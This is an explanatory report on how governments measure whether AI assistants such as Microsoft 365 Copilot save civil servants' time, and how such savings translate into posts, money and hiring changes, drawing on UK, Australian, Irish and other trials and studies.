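None of these designs measures whether the work is still good. In the grants example, the evaluators cannot directly observe whether an officer was right to reject an application, so they count successful appeals in both groups. A benefits office could measure working times from the date stamps in its claims system, without asking anyone for an estimate.

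### Asking users how much time they saved

The largest pilot estimated time saved from a user survey instead of using any of these designs. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, 20,000 staff in 12 UK government organisations had licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. The Government Digital Service reported the results in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users answered a survey that asked how much time Copilot saved them each day, in bands from less than 5 minutes to more than an hour. The analysts gave each person the midpoint of the chosen band, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. In the same survey, 17% noticed no clear saving.

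The people who replied were probably keener on Copilot than those who did not. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. These measures differ slightly, but the gap is wide. If everyone who did not reply had saved nothing, the average over all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is extreme, and the true average may lie anywhere between 9 minutes and the respondents' figure. The survey also cannot show whether respondents judged their own savings correctly, and nobody without Copilot answered comparable questions.

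In a written statement to the UK Parliament (2025), a minister said that the experiment had used "a robust methodology". The Government Digital Service was more careful and advised readers to consider the self-reported savings alongside other research on the value of such figures. The figure of 26 minutes a day measures users' impressions of the time they saved, and converting it into a number of staff posts would take several more steps.

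Australia ran a similar trial from January to June 2024, with more than 5,765 Copilot licences. Agencies nominated staff, or staff nominated themselves. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Executive summary*, participants estimate they saved around an hour on summarising, writing first drafts and searching for information. The agency describes this hour both as the saving from one such activity and as a daily saving, which are very different for someone who writes five summaries a day. Only a third of participants used Copilot daily, and up to 7% said it added time to some activities.

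The Australian managers' opinions add little support. About 65% of them saw their team's productivity rise, but in a survey during the trial 61% could not confidently identify which work Copilot had produced. At least 2,000 people contributed to the evaluation, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix B*. The agency's *Methodological limitations* acknowledges that the mix of jobs among participants differed from that of the public service as a whole, and that several agencies ran their own evaluations instead of joining the central one.

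Programmers reported the biggest daily saving. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the UK government tested assistants that suggest code as the user types. Users estimated that they saved 56 minutes per working day, or 28 days a year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025). More than 1,000 specialists in 50 departments and agencies took part, according to Markson's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (2025).

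Programmers chose whether to take part in the Government Digital Service's trial of AI coding assistants. *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) reports that 2,500 licences were offered, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* reports that staff redeemed 1,273 of them. About half the licences therefore went unused, and how much time they would have saved other staff is unknown. The trial also collected usage logs, including the share of suggestions that programmers accepted. These logs are better evidence of use than of time saved, because a programmer can accept a block of code in a second and spend an hour correcting it. Users' sense of how fast they work can also differ from measured times.

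### Counting wasted work as time lost

The Department for Business and Trade also relied on what users reported, but it asked about individual tasks and corrected the answers. It had 1,000 Copilot licences from October to December 2024. Volunteers received about 70% of them, and the department gave the rest to a random sample of staff, spread across directorates and grades, to make the users more typical. This was close to a randomised trial, but the department used the draw only to choose users. It did not measure a random sample of the staff who missed out, so it could not compare the two groups.

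The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) draws on diaries that licence holders were asked to keep of every task they did with Copilot during one week in November. The department received 300 diaries, a response rate of 32%, covering 1,424 uses. Volunteers wrote 82% of the diaries, which implies that roughly 35% of volunteers responded, compared with 18% of people who were given a licence at random. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups, but it did not test for a difference in time saved.

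For each use, participants recorded in the diary how long the task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The difference is the raw saving. They also answered two less common questions: whether they used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task without it. If either answer was no, the department discarded the raw saving and counted the time spent with Copilot as a loss. The table shows this rule applied to an invented official's week.

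| Use of Copilot | Hours with Copilot | Estimated hours without | Raw saving | Corrected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a briefing and uses it | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Summarises research, then discards the summary | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Makes pictures for slides that would have had none | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Writes an email and sends it | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 2.75 | 7.0 | 4.25 | 0.75 |

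The corrected total is the right one for counting hours. Without Copilot, the official would have spent 5.5 hours on the briefing, the research and the email, and none on pictures. With Copilot, the official spends 2.75 hours plus another 2 doing the research summary by hand, for a total of 4.75 hours. The saving is 0.75 hours, less than a fifth of the raw figure.

In the real diaries, the correction reduced the estimated time savings slightly for some tasks and sharply for others. The saving per use fell from 1.5 hours to 1.3 for drafting documents, from 2.0 to 0.6 for data analysis, from 1.7 to 0.4 for editing, and from 2.1 to 0.5 for brainstorming. Image generation went from saving 1.5 hours to losing 0.5. Most of the fall in editing came from tasks that people did only because they had Copilot, while the fall in image generation came mainly from pictures that nobody used.

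The rule gives extra tasks no value, so it understates the benefit of Copilot. An official who checks the tone of an email only because Copilot makes it easy may send a better email. This augmentation uses staff time instead of freeing it, so the rule is sound for measuring labour substitution. The rule also doesn't correct users' estimates of how long tasks would take without Copilot. Someone who overestimates how long a briefing used to take will report too large a saving, and the error will remain after the correction.

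The department checked the guesses by watching 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst scored the results out of 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
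| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With 11 people spread over four tasks, some of these averages must be based on two or three people, and differences in skill could explain much of the results. They are still useful as a warning that timings and self-reported savings can mislead. People using Copilot made slides 42% faster, but the slides were mostly wrong. In the diaries, people reported saving 0.6 hours per use on data analysis, but those observed using Copilot for it took longer and made more mistakes.

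Usage logs also provide a check on the cross-government figure of 26 minutes saved a day, since this department was one of the 12 organisations in that trial. Its licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or 1.1 a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes on average to reach 26 minutes a day. Some actions may have saved that much, but an average of 23 minutes is hard to believe when writing an email saved only 12 minutes by the users' own corrected estimates.

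The department found no robust evidence that the time saved was raising productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. It said that productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on this. The result is therefore weak evidence against a gain. Interviewees said the saved time went on policy work, strategy and training, and in some cases on a lunchtime walk.

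### Comparing users with non-users

The Department for Work and Pensions was the first UK department to publish a Copilot evaluation with a large comparison group. From October 2024 to March 2025, it gave licences to 3,549 head-office staff who had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues. Frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, did not take part. Both this department and the Department for Business and Trade also took part in the cross-government trial and supplied some of the participants behind its 26-minute result, so the three UK Copilot results are not independent.

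For *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions surveyed Copilot users in February 2025 and received 1,716 replies, a response rate of 48%. In March, it surveyed a random sample of staff without licences, chosen to match the users' mix of grades and business areas, and received 2,535 replies, or 27%. The department then used regression to compare the two groups' answers while holding other characteristics constant. It estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day relative to staff without licences, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 22 minutes.

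The interval is narrow, but it covers only sampling error. The choice of characteristics to hold constant matters far more:

- With nothing held constant, the estimate was 10 minutes.
- With grade, gender, age, job type, health and business area held constant, it was 11.
- Once interest in AI was added, it rose to 19, and experience with AI tools left it there.

The department's explanation is that people who are keen on AI already spend longer on such tasks, perhaps because they enjoy refining an email, so a plain comparison hides part of the saving. This may be right, but the department had no baseline, and it asked people how interested they had been in Copilot only after they had used it for months. Half the users recalled being extremely interested when they first heard of it, and 77% were extremely interested in keeping it. If good experiences affected those memories, adjusting for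 interest would distort the estimate. The department fixed its analysis plan before collecting the data, so it did not pick the largest number after seeing the results. Readers can still treat the range from 10 to 19 as a fairer summary of the evidence than 19 alone.

The 19 minutes is an average across eight routine tasks, including emails, searching, summarising and scheduling, not a total for the day. The estimates for individual tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching, and add up to 155 minutes, about a third of the working day. But when users were asked directly, only 30% put their total saving above an hour. The most likely explanation is that something other than Copilot caused part of the measured difference. The Department for Work and Pensions describes the outcome as time saved in one place and time spent in another, so it is unclear what people without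 Copilot were estimating.

Survey bands add their own uncertainty. When asked directly, 30% of the users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 27% said less than 30. Counting each answer at the midpoint of its band, as the cross-government trial did, gives an average of about 37 minutes. Counting it at the bottom, as this department did for the eight tasks, gives about 28. This nine-minute difference comes only from how the answers are counted and is separate from any error in the answers themselves.

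### Randomising set tasks

A randomized trial at the Central Bank of Ireland avoided the selection problem. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 143 of the bank's staff, about 7% of the total. Each participant chose a document task or a data task and first did a shorter version without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to use a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the rest to work without it.

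In the document task, participants answered questions about a long report on an insurer's finances and management. Those with AI took 33 minutes on average, 34% less than the 50 minutes taken by those without it. Two graders who did not know who had used AI gave the AI group an average of 2.21 out of 4, 17% higher than the other group's 1.89. The gain in quality was about 12% after adjusting for the baseline test and people's backgrounds. The AI did best on questions whose answer lay in one section of the report and worst on those that required material from throughout it.

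Part of the quality gain may come from how the researchers worded the questions. Some could reasonably be answered "yes" or "no", and on two of these, 35% and 25% of the people without AI answered that way. Those answers scored 0 or 1. The AI tool usually wrote longer answers, which scored higher even when they were no more correct.

In the data task, participants answered questions about a large insurance dataset. Those without AI worked in Excel, with summary tables already prepared. They scored 36.5 out of 40, while those with AI scored 32.3, or 12% lower. Both groups took about the same time. Because participants had chosen their task, many in this one were data specialists, and 49 of the 67 had scored full marks on the baseline test. The result suggests that the tool hindered people who already knew what to do. Novices might have had different results.

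The lottery does not remove every problem. Participants worked unsupervised and recorded their own times, and nobody enforced the time limit. About a quarter of participants dropped out of each task, which can make the groups less comparable if, say, the busiest people in one group give up. Fitzpatrick and colleagues also report that some participants spent time exploring the tool and checking its answers, so practised users might save more.

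The people who scored worst on the first document test improved most with AI, from 1.38 to 2.12. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because people selected for one low score tend to do better the next time. The figures for the stronger half are more convincing because they include a comparison with people who didn't use AI. Both groups' scores fell on the harder second test, but they fell less with AI (from 2.67 to 2.28) than without it (from 2.72 to 2.05).

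This is the strongest evidence of cause and effect among these pilots, but it covers an hour of work that the researchers set. To apply the result to a real job, an agency needs to know how much of the job resembles that work. In the invented benefits office, reading the file takes 50 of the 150 minutes that a caseworker spends on a claim. If AI cut reading time by the same 34%, it would save 17 minutes, or 11% of the claim, before subtracting time for any extra checking. An agency that applied the 34% to the whole payroll would overstate the saving threefold.

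### Measuring newer tools

These trials all tested tools from 2024 and early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The poor results for data analysis are probably the most out of date, because later models are much better at writing and running the code it needs. The trials cannot show how much larger the savings would be now, because that also depends on how staff use the tools. The Treasury therefore advises evaluators to name the exact model they tested and to repeat the evaluation as the tool changes.

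Government evaluation of AI tools has been slower than the technology. The Department for Business and Trade tested Redbox, a chat tool it had built, from December 2024 to March 2025. By February 2026, it had moved on to software with separate tools for particular jobs, such as checking submissions and looking up companies (Department for Business and Trade, *From Redbox to Assist*, 2026). The department's successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, published its evaluation of the Redbox trial, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), on 28 September 2026, eighteen months after the trial ended.

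Randomised evidence on AI agents, which carry out several steps of a job without a prompt for each, comes from more specialised work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an agent built to help IT administrators with the rules that govern who may sign in to an organisation's systems. Administrators with the agent were 48% more accurate on average than those without it, and finished 43% faster when accuracy was held constant. Accuracy improved most, by more than 200%, when they had to find gaps in the existing rules, and they were 60% faster at merging overlapping ones. The researchers think that the administrators skipped the slow searching and spent their effort on checking and deciding.

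Agents also make it unclear how to answer the usual survey question of how long a task took. Suppose an agent spends 40 minutes assembling a claimant's file while the caseworker interviews somebody else, and the caseworker then checks the file for 10 minutes. The task took 50 minutes from start to finish, but only 10 minutes of the caseworker's time. A caseworker filling in a time diary could report either number. An evaluator studying staffing needs the 10 minutes, plus any time the caseworker spent instructing the agent or correcting its work.

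## Converting time saved into posts and money

In June 2025, the UK government press release *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* equated the 26 minutes a day that Copilot users reported saving, across 20,000 staff, with "giving 1,130 people a full year back" to spend on higher-value work. The government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), which advises officials on making the financial case for digital projects, repeats the figure.

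The sum is short:

20,000 people × 26 minutes = 520,000 minutes, or 8,667 hours a day

8,667 hours ÷ 7.4 hours in a working day = about 1,170 people

If 20,000 people each save 13 days a year, the total is 260,000 days. Dividing that by a working year of 230 days gives 1,130 posts. The official number is slightly lower, probably because of rounding.

The Department for Work and Pensions compared users with non-users and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The same calculation with that figure gives 6,333 hours a day, or about 860 people. A note to the press release describes the 26 minutes as an average across all 20,000 participants, but only about a third of them answered the survey it comes from. If the rest saved nothing, the original total drops to about 400 people.

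All of these figures are hours saved divided by the length of a working day. They do not show how many posts could be cut, because each of the 20,000 people still has nearly seven hours of work to do each day.

### Pooling fractions of a post

Saving 26 minutes a day frees 5.9% of a 7.4-hour working day. A team of eight frees about three and a half hours a day, or 0.47 of a post, which is not enough to remove one. Freeing a whole post takes about 17 people, and their jobs must be similar enough for the other 16 to take over the work of the person who leaves.

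The table divides the 20,000 staff into groups whose members can cover for one another, and counts only whole posts.

| People in each group | Posts freed per group at 26 minutes | Whole posts across all groups at 26 minutes | Whole posts across all groups at 19 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 800 | 800 |
| 100 | 5.86 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 58.6 | 1,160 | 840 |

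Counting only whole posts slightly understates the possible savings, because agencies can merge neighbouring teams or let somebody who wants shorter hours go part-time. But the number of people doing the same job matters more than the seven-minute difference between the two estimates. A benefits office with 1,000 caseworkers doing the same job could turn nearly all its saved time into posts. The Copilot trial covered 12 organisations, and its users ranged from policy officials to the work coaches who help jobseekers, so the 26 minutes a policy official saves cannot be used to interview a jobseeker.

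The same difficulty arises within one person's day. Saving a few minutes on each of many tasks rarely frees a useful block of time, according to the *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), which the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, wrote for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies.

### Where the minutes go

Parallel Parliament's *Civil Service* (2025) records a minister agreeing in September 2025 with Viscount Camrose, a Conservative peer, that time savings are not the same as productivity. The minister expected about half the saved time to go on core tasks, a quarter on strategic and creative work, and a quarter on staff well-being. On that split, 13 of the 26 minutes saved would go back into core work, equivalent to about 585 people. The split came from "studies elsewhere and across business", not from measurements of civil servants.

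Governments may also prefer to use the time saved for something other than cutting posts. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented the hours saved by programmers across government as a way to build more technology. In France, a ten-month trial of an AI assistant cut time spent writing by about 12% and summarising by 16%, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). The French government is now giving the assistant to all public-sector workers, but has said it will not accept an AI that replaces civil servants.

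Checking uses up more of the time saved, as much as half of it in the invented benefits office. Users who report a net saving may have subtracted the time they spent checking, but they cannot know how long a manager or lawyer spent on the same document. The National Audit Office warns that faster individual steps do not automatically raise throughput where work needs approval or judgement. If officials draft briefings in half the time and send twice as many, the director who approves them has more to read.

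Staff also spend time on tasks they would not do without the tool. The Department for Business and Trade corrected its diary data for these tasks and for output that nobody used, which reduced the saving per use by 13% for drafting and 76% for editing. The cross-government survey made no such correction. Applying the same reductions to its 26 minutes gives a saving of about 6 to 23 minutes, or 280 to 1,000 people. This range is only a rough guide, because the reductions come from single tasks in one department.

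Clearing a backlog can use up the remaining time saved for a while. Suppose the benefits office has 90,000 undecided claims when the AI arrives. Its 1,000 caseworkers can now decide 75,000 claims a month while 60,000 new ones come in, so they clear the backlog in six months. Until then, the office needs every caseworker, even though each claim already takes a fifth less time. An evaluator who counts posts after five months will find no change, but may find 200 fewer after a year.

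Measuring the hours per claim directly is safer than multiplying all these losses together to get a single conversion rate from minutes to posts. Multiplying them would count some minutes twice, because an afternoon spent making unnecessary slides is both a task created by the tool and time moved to other work.

### Cashable and non-cashable savings

A cashable saving lowers what an agency spends, while a non-cashable saving frees time that staff use for something else. The benefits office's AI frees the time of 200 caseworkers, who cost £32,000 a year each. If the office employs 200 fewer people and its budget shrinks to match, it makes a cashable saving of £6.4 million a year. If it keeps them and decides 15,000 more claims a month, claimants get quicker decisions but the Treasury gets no money back.

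Avoided hiring is harder to classify. If the office had planned to recruit 100 more caseworkers and no longer needs them, its spending will be lower than planned but no lower than last year. Whether this saves any cash depends on whether its budget already included those salaries.

An official told a House of Commons committee that auditors had checked government savings of £4.4 billion for 2021–22, of which £3.4 billion, or more than three quarters, were cashable. Cost reductions make up a much smaller share of the savings expected from AI. The UK government framework estimates that AI could save the Civil Service £6.3 billion a year, with £1.1 billion (17%) from cost reductions and £5.2 billion from productivity gains. This estimate is also much weaker evidence than the audited savings, because it is based on a language model's scores for 1.5 million tasks in job descriptions and not on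 accounts.

The framework equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would value an hour of a civil servant's time at £1,000. If the hours are per week, the value is about £19 an hour, a plausible rate of pay. Anyone using the figure in a business case should recalculate the hours.

Under the framework, officials should value an AI project by identifying the roles and tasks it affects, estimating the time those tasks take, and multiplying the time saved by average salary. They may treat the result as a reduction in FTE only "in extreme cases", such as a chatbot that allows a call centre to close. This is consistent with the pooling arithmetic, since an assistant that shortens everybody's emails removes only a small part of each job.

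Even then, cash savings can be hard to trace. The framework gives the example of Citizens Advice Scotland, a charity network, which used an AI system to cut annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000 and moved advisers from its contact centre to frontline work. If those advisers filled vacancies the charity would otherwise have hired for, it saved the salaries of those new hires. If they were extra frontline staff, the contact centre's costs fell but the advisers' salaries moved to another budget.

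The trade publication Verdict valued the 1,130 years of work at about £50 million and the licences for 20,000 people at just over £5.5 million a year at list price. The ninefold return this implies is not necessarily a cash saving, because departments pay for the licences whatever happens with the time. At Verdict's value of about £44,000 per person, they would have to do without about 125 posts to recover the price of the licences. Training, security and new technical staff would raise that number. In a March 2026 letter, *AI efficiencies* (House of Commons, 2026), Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, asked the head of the Cabinet Office how the government had allowed for these costs.

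Agencies also need to know what their work cost before they adopted AI. The National Audit Office's *Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity* reports that departments know their total running costs, but that some lack a detailed understanding of where costs are high. An office that does not know what it spent on deciding a claim cannot show that AI has reduced that cost. In its guide to AI, the National Audit Office concludes that experience in government and business has not yet borne out promises of large financial savings.

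### How the government reached £45 billion

The government presents its AI trials alongside a much larger estimate of the benefits of digitisation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimated that full digitisation could bring the public sector more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits. This consists of £36 billion from simplifying and automating services, £4 billion from moving transactions online, and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error. These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding. AI could contribute to all three, but the total also includes gains from ordinary online forms and better data checks.

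Officials derived the £36 billion by analysing central government, the NHS and the police, then scaling up the result to the whole public sector, according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, which draws on a minister's note to a parliamentary committee. In the note, £36 billion is the conservative estimate and £72 billion the upper limit, with no date for either. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told the committee that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess".

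The analysis behind the number measured how routine each job was. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports that it classed as routine 62% of the work of administrative assistants, the most junior grade, 48% of executive officers' work, and none of senior civil servants' work. The methodology note, quoted by Verdict, states that the analysis "does not assess the current feasibility of automating" these tasks with existing AI. The routine share is therefore a weaker guide to AI's potential than an exposure score. Some routine tasks, such as scanning paper files, need a person at the machine, and AI does some non-routine tasks well, such as summarising a long report for a minister.

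Ministers have been vague about how much of the £45 billion is cash. In April 2025, one told Parliament that a "sizable proportion" should be cashable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). Asked a month later for the cashable and non-cashable amounts, the minister said the estimate included both and was meant to show "the value at stake", also according to Parallel Parliament. Any project would need its own appraisal under the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for assessing spending.

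The Treasury has been even more cautious. Asked why the 2025 Spending Review had left out the £45 billion, a Treasury minister called it a long-term estimate and pointed instead to a target of at least 5% savings in every department by 2028–29, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). In October 2026, the Treasury announced £16 billion of efficiencies and savings, and The Straits Times found that the announcement mentioned AI in places but gave no figure for it. A department that has found cashable savings from AI should be able to point to a budget line that has shrunk, but so far the Treasury has not published one.

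### When the public uses AI too

The calculations so far assume that the public asks for the same amount of work, but people now use chatbots to write complaints, claims and appeals that agencies have to answer. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched for surges in demand in 12 countries and documented 84 cases in 11 of them.

The researchers used language models to list 2,288 services and gather public information about them, and a person reviewed every case before it entered the dataset. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source attributing the change to AI. Government officials made that attribution in 58 cases (69%), and only outside sources made it in the other 26. In 87% of cases, the main mechanism was that AI made legally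 sophisticated text easy to produce, which a person submitted in the usual way.

Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, and some cases showed both. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people applied for disability benefit with medical certificates forged with AI.

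These cases do not show how much extra work AI has caused. Only 25 of the 84 have figures for volume over time, and in some of those the volume began rising before ChatGPT appeared. Officials may blame AI for a surge that had another cause, or fail to notice AI use in a short online form. Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects so far as moderate and make no causal or statistical claims.

*The New Pro Se* (2026) examined 12,451 complaints by people representing themselves in US federal civil cases. Among complaints not written on a standard form, those flagged as AI-written had a median density of legal citations 51% higher than complaints from before generative AI, so court staff may have to check more references in each one. On standard forms, the flagged complaints had fewer citations than the others, which suggests that a form limits how much extra text AI can add.

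Rising demand can cancel a time saving surprisingly quickly:

rise in requests that uses up the saving = saving per request ÷ (1 − saving per request)

The benefits office saves 20% of staff time on each claim, so a 25% rise in claims, to 75,000 a month, would keep all 1,000 caseworkers busy. For an office that saves 5.9%, a rise of 6.2% is enough. The German courts would need to save about 35% of the time on each case to handle 55% more cases with the same staff, even if the new cases took no longer than the old ones.

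The benefits office still has 1,000 caseworkers, but without its AI, 75,000 claims would have needed 1,250, so the AI did the work of 250 people. If claimants' use of AI caused the extra claims, AI as a whole left the office's staffing unchanged. Both conclusions are correct, so a study needs to state whether its counterfactual removes AI from the office alone or from the public as well.

Agencies can also bring demand back down. Governments had responded in 56% of the cases, 14 times by making requests harder to submit and 21 times by introducing AI tools of their own. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. A fee may reduce the number of requests and the staff hours spent on them, but some people with genuine requests will give up. Because this reduces the service, an evaluator should not count the hours saved as labour substitution.

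### The case for a hiring freeze

A department can turn saved time into savings by not replacing some of the people who leave. Gavin Sneddon, an analyst quoted by Verdict, is therefore too strict when he argues that saved time becomes a saving only when a restructuring makes people redundant. If a department of 10,000 saves 26 minutes per person per day, it frees time worth about 590 posts. If 7% of its staff leave each year, it can refill about 110 of the 700 vacancies and reach the lower staffing level within a year without dismissing anybody.

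A hiring freeze may also recover saved time that would otherwise be lost. In a full team, staff have little reason to pool their spare minutes, so the time goes on strategy papers or longer breaks. When a colleague leaves and the work remains, staff have to find time for it, and they can use the minutes that the minister expected to go on creative work and well-being. Supporters of a freeze can reasonably argue that pilots understate how far staffing could fall, because they measure offices under no pressure to shrink.

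The UK has set up conditions of this kind. The 2025 Spending Review gave departments targets for cutting their administration budgets. According to the National Audit Office, at least 8,500 officials should leave through the exit schemes departments have planned to 2027. The government is combining its budget plans with incentives for staff to leave, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, welcomed its decision to stick to those plans.

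However, people do not leave from the places where time has been saved. When one member of a team of eight goes, their work still takes 6 hours and 58 minutes a day with AI, and the other seven have about 3 hours a day free between them. The team is nearly 4 hours short every day. Unless the department moves somebody in from another team, the gap will lead to overtime, a queue, skipped checks or work sent to a supplier. A freeze therefore works best where managers can transfer staff between similar jobs, which pooling also requires.

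A freeze also removes posts whether or not the software has saved any time, so evaluators have to look at how offices manage afterwards. If AI is doing part of the work, offices that have the tool should cope with their vacancies better than similar offices that don't, without longer queues or more errors, and should still be coping a few years later. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, told The Straits Times that hiring had increased after previous cuts to the Dutch civil service.

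## Finding staffing effects in hiring and payroll records

Agencies already keep job adverts, payrolls, timesheets and case-management records, which show whether an office is managing with fewer people. These records cover all staff, including those who would never answer a survey about Copilot, and nobody fills them in with AI in mind. But payroll records don't show why a post has gone. To link the loss to AI, an evaluator has to choose which record to use as the outcome, establish when AI was introduced, and find offices or jobs to compare.

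### Adverts, posts or hours

Job adverts usually change first, because a department that needs fewer people will normally start by not replacing those who leave. Ledingham and colleagues report that resignations and retirements made up 74% of departures from the UK Civil Service in 2026, and official principles commit departments to trying to avoid compulsory redundancies.

However, job adverts can fall while staffing stays the same. Suppose 100 people leave an office of 1,000 in one year and only 80 leave the next, because other employers have stopped hiring. The office needs 20 fewer recruits to stay the same size, so its adverts fall by a fifth. Payroll figures for full-time equivalent (FTE) staff avoid this error, but they change slowly, and they leave out people on suppliers' payrolls.

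Hours per case come closest to the definition of labour substitution, provided the evaluator includes contractor hours and counts all completed cases, including those that software settles alone. Suppose staff spend 500 hours on 1,000 cases, half of them simple cases that take 0.2 hours each and half complex cases that take 0.8. If software then settles all the simple cases, staff spend 400 hours on the remaining 500. Hours per case handled by staff rise from 0.5 to 0.8, even though hours per 1,000 completed cases fall from 500 to 400.

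### Recruitment in 949 groups of jobs

Ledingham and colleagues used job adverts to test whether the Civil Service cut recruitment more in jobs where AI could do more of the work. They grouped posts by department, profession and grade, and kept the 949 groups with at least 40 posts advertised before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They counted the posts advertised in each group every month from October 2019 to March 2026, giving 74,022 monthly counts.

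Each group's exposure is the average score of its adverts from before the release, and it stays fixed afterwards. Otherwise, a department that rewrote its job descriptions because of AI would change its own exposure, and the measure would mix up cause and effect.

The regression asks whether recruitment fell further in more exposed groups than in less exposed ones. In words:

posts advertised = the group's usual level + the month's level across all groups + exposure × an effect for each year since the release + spread of exposure among tasks × an effect for each year + everything else

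In symbols, for group i in month t:

arcsinh(nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + γₜ + Σₖ β₁ₖ(μᵢ × Dₖₜ) + Σₖ β₂ₖ(σᵢ² × Dₖₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here n is the number of posts advertised, α the group's usual level, γ the level for the month, μ the group's average exposure and σ² the spread of scores among its tasks. D equals 1 in the k-th year after the release and 0 otherwise. The α terms remove permanent differences between groups, such as size, and the γ terms remove anything that affects every group equally, such as a lockdown. β₁ then measures the extra change in more exposed groups. Arcsinh behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also works for zero, which is needed because groups advertised nothing in about 40% of the group-months.

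In the second year after the release, β₁ was −2.183. The standard deviation of exposure across the groups is 0.048, so a group whose exposure is one standard deviation higher than another's has an arcsinh(n) about 0.105 lower than it would otherwise have had. The median group, which advertised three posts a month, would instead advertise about 2.7, a fall of 10.4%, or roughly 32 posts a year instead of 36.

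The result held when Ledingham and colleagues changed the minimum group size from 40 posts to values between 5 and 150, when they changed the weights on the tasks in each advert, and when they dropped the 50 largest groups. Dropping the largest groups was important because 4% of adverts offer ten or more posts each and account for almost half of all posts, so a few national campaigns could have produced the result. The coefficient on the spread of exposure among tasks was positive, as it would be if staff were moving into the tasks AI cannot do, but it was not statistically significant in any year.

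The 10.4% is a difference between groups, so it cannot be converted into a number of lost posts. If AI had reduced recruitment equally in every group, the month effects would have absorbed the reduction and the regression would have shown no effect. If departments had moved their recruitment budgets from exposed jobs to other jobs, the regression would have shown a fall even though the total number of posts had not changed. The percentage is also harder to interpret because part of it comes from groups that stopped advertising altogether in some months.

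### The drift before ChatGPT

A difference-in-differences analysis is convincing only if the groups were on parallel trends beforehand, and these were not. Ledingham and colleagues ran the regression on only the 38 months before ChatGPT's release, divided into three periods. Compared with the first period, the coefficient on exposure was −0.76 in the second, which could be due to chance, and −1.25 in the third, from October 2021 to November 2022, which probably was not (p = 0.016). The more exposed groups were already falling behind the less exposed ones before anyone in government could have used ChatGPT.

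The drift came before the release, so it cannot be an effect of AI. Ledingham and colleagues argue that for the same reason it cannot explain the later fall, but whatever caused the drift may have continued. A rough check is to draw a straight line from the first period to the third and extend it. The table compares the result with the published estimates for the median group. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if exposure made no difference.

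| Period | Published change per standard deviation of exposure | p-value | Change if the earlier drift had simply continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 – Oct 2023 | −4.8% | 0.057 | about −6% |
| Nov 2023 – Oct 2024 | −10.4% | 0.0001 | about −9% |
| Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 | −10.4% | 0.0002 | about −11% |
| Nov 2025 – Mar 2026 | −11.5% | 0.0009 | about −13% |

A trend that began before ChatGPT would thus produce nearly the same figures. The trend line is crude because its first period includes the first lockdown, when monthly adverts fell from around 3,000 to fewer than 1,400, and a slope that starts there could easily be wrong. When Ledingham and colleagues measured the change against July 2021 to November 2022 only, the second-year coefficient shrank from −2.18 to −1.78, or a fall of about 9%, and remained clearly different from zero. The published effect also levels off after the second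 year, while the drift from an earlier trend would have kept growing. An AI effect is still possible, but the recruitment figures can be explained without one. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar early decline outside the UK.

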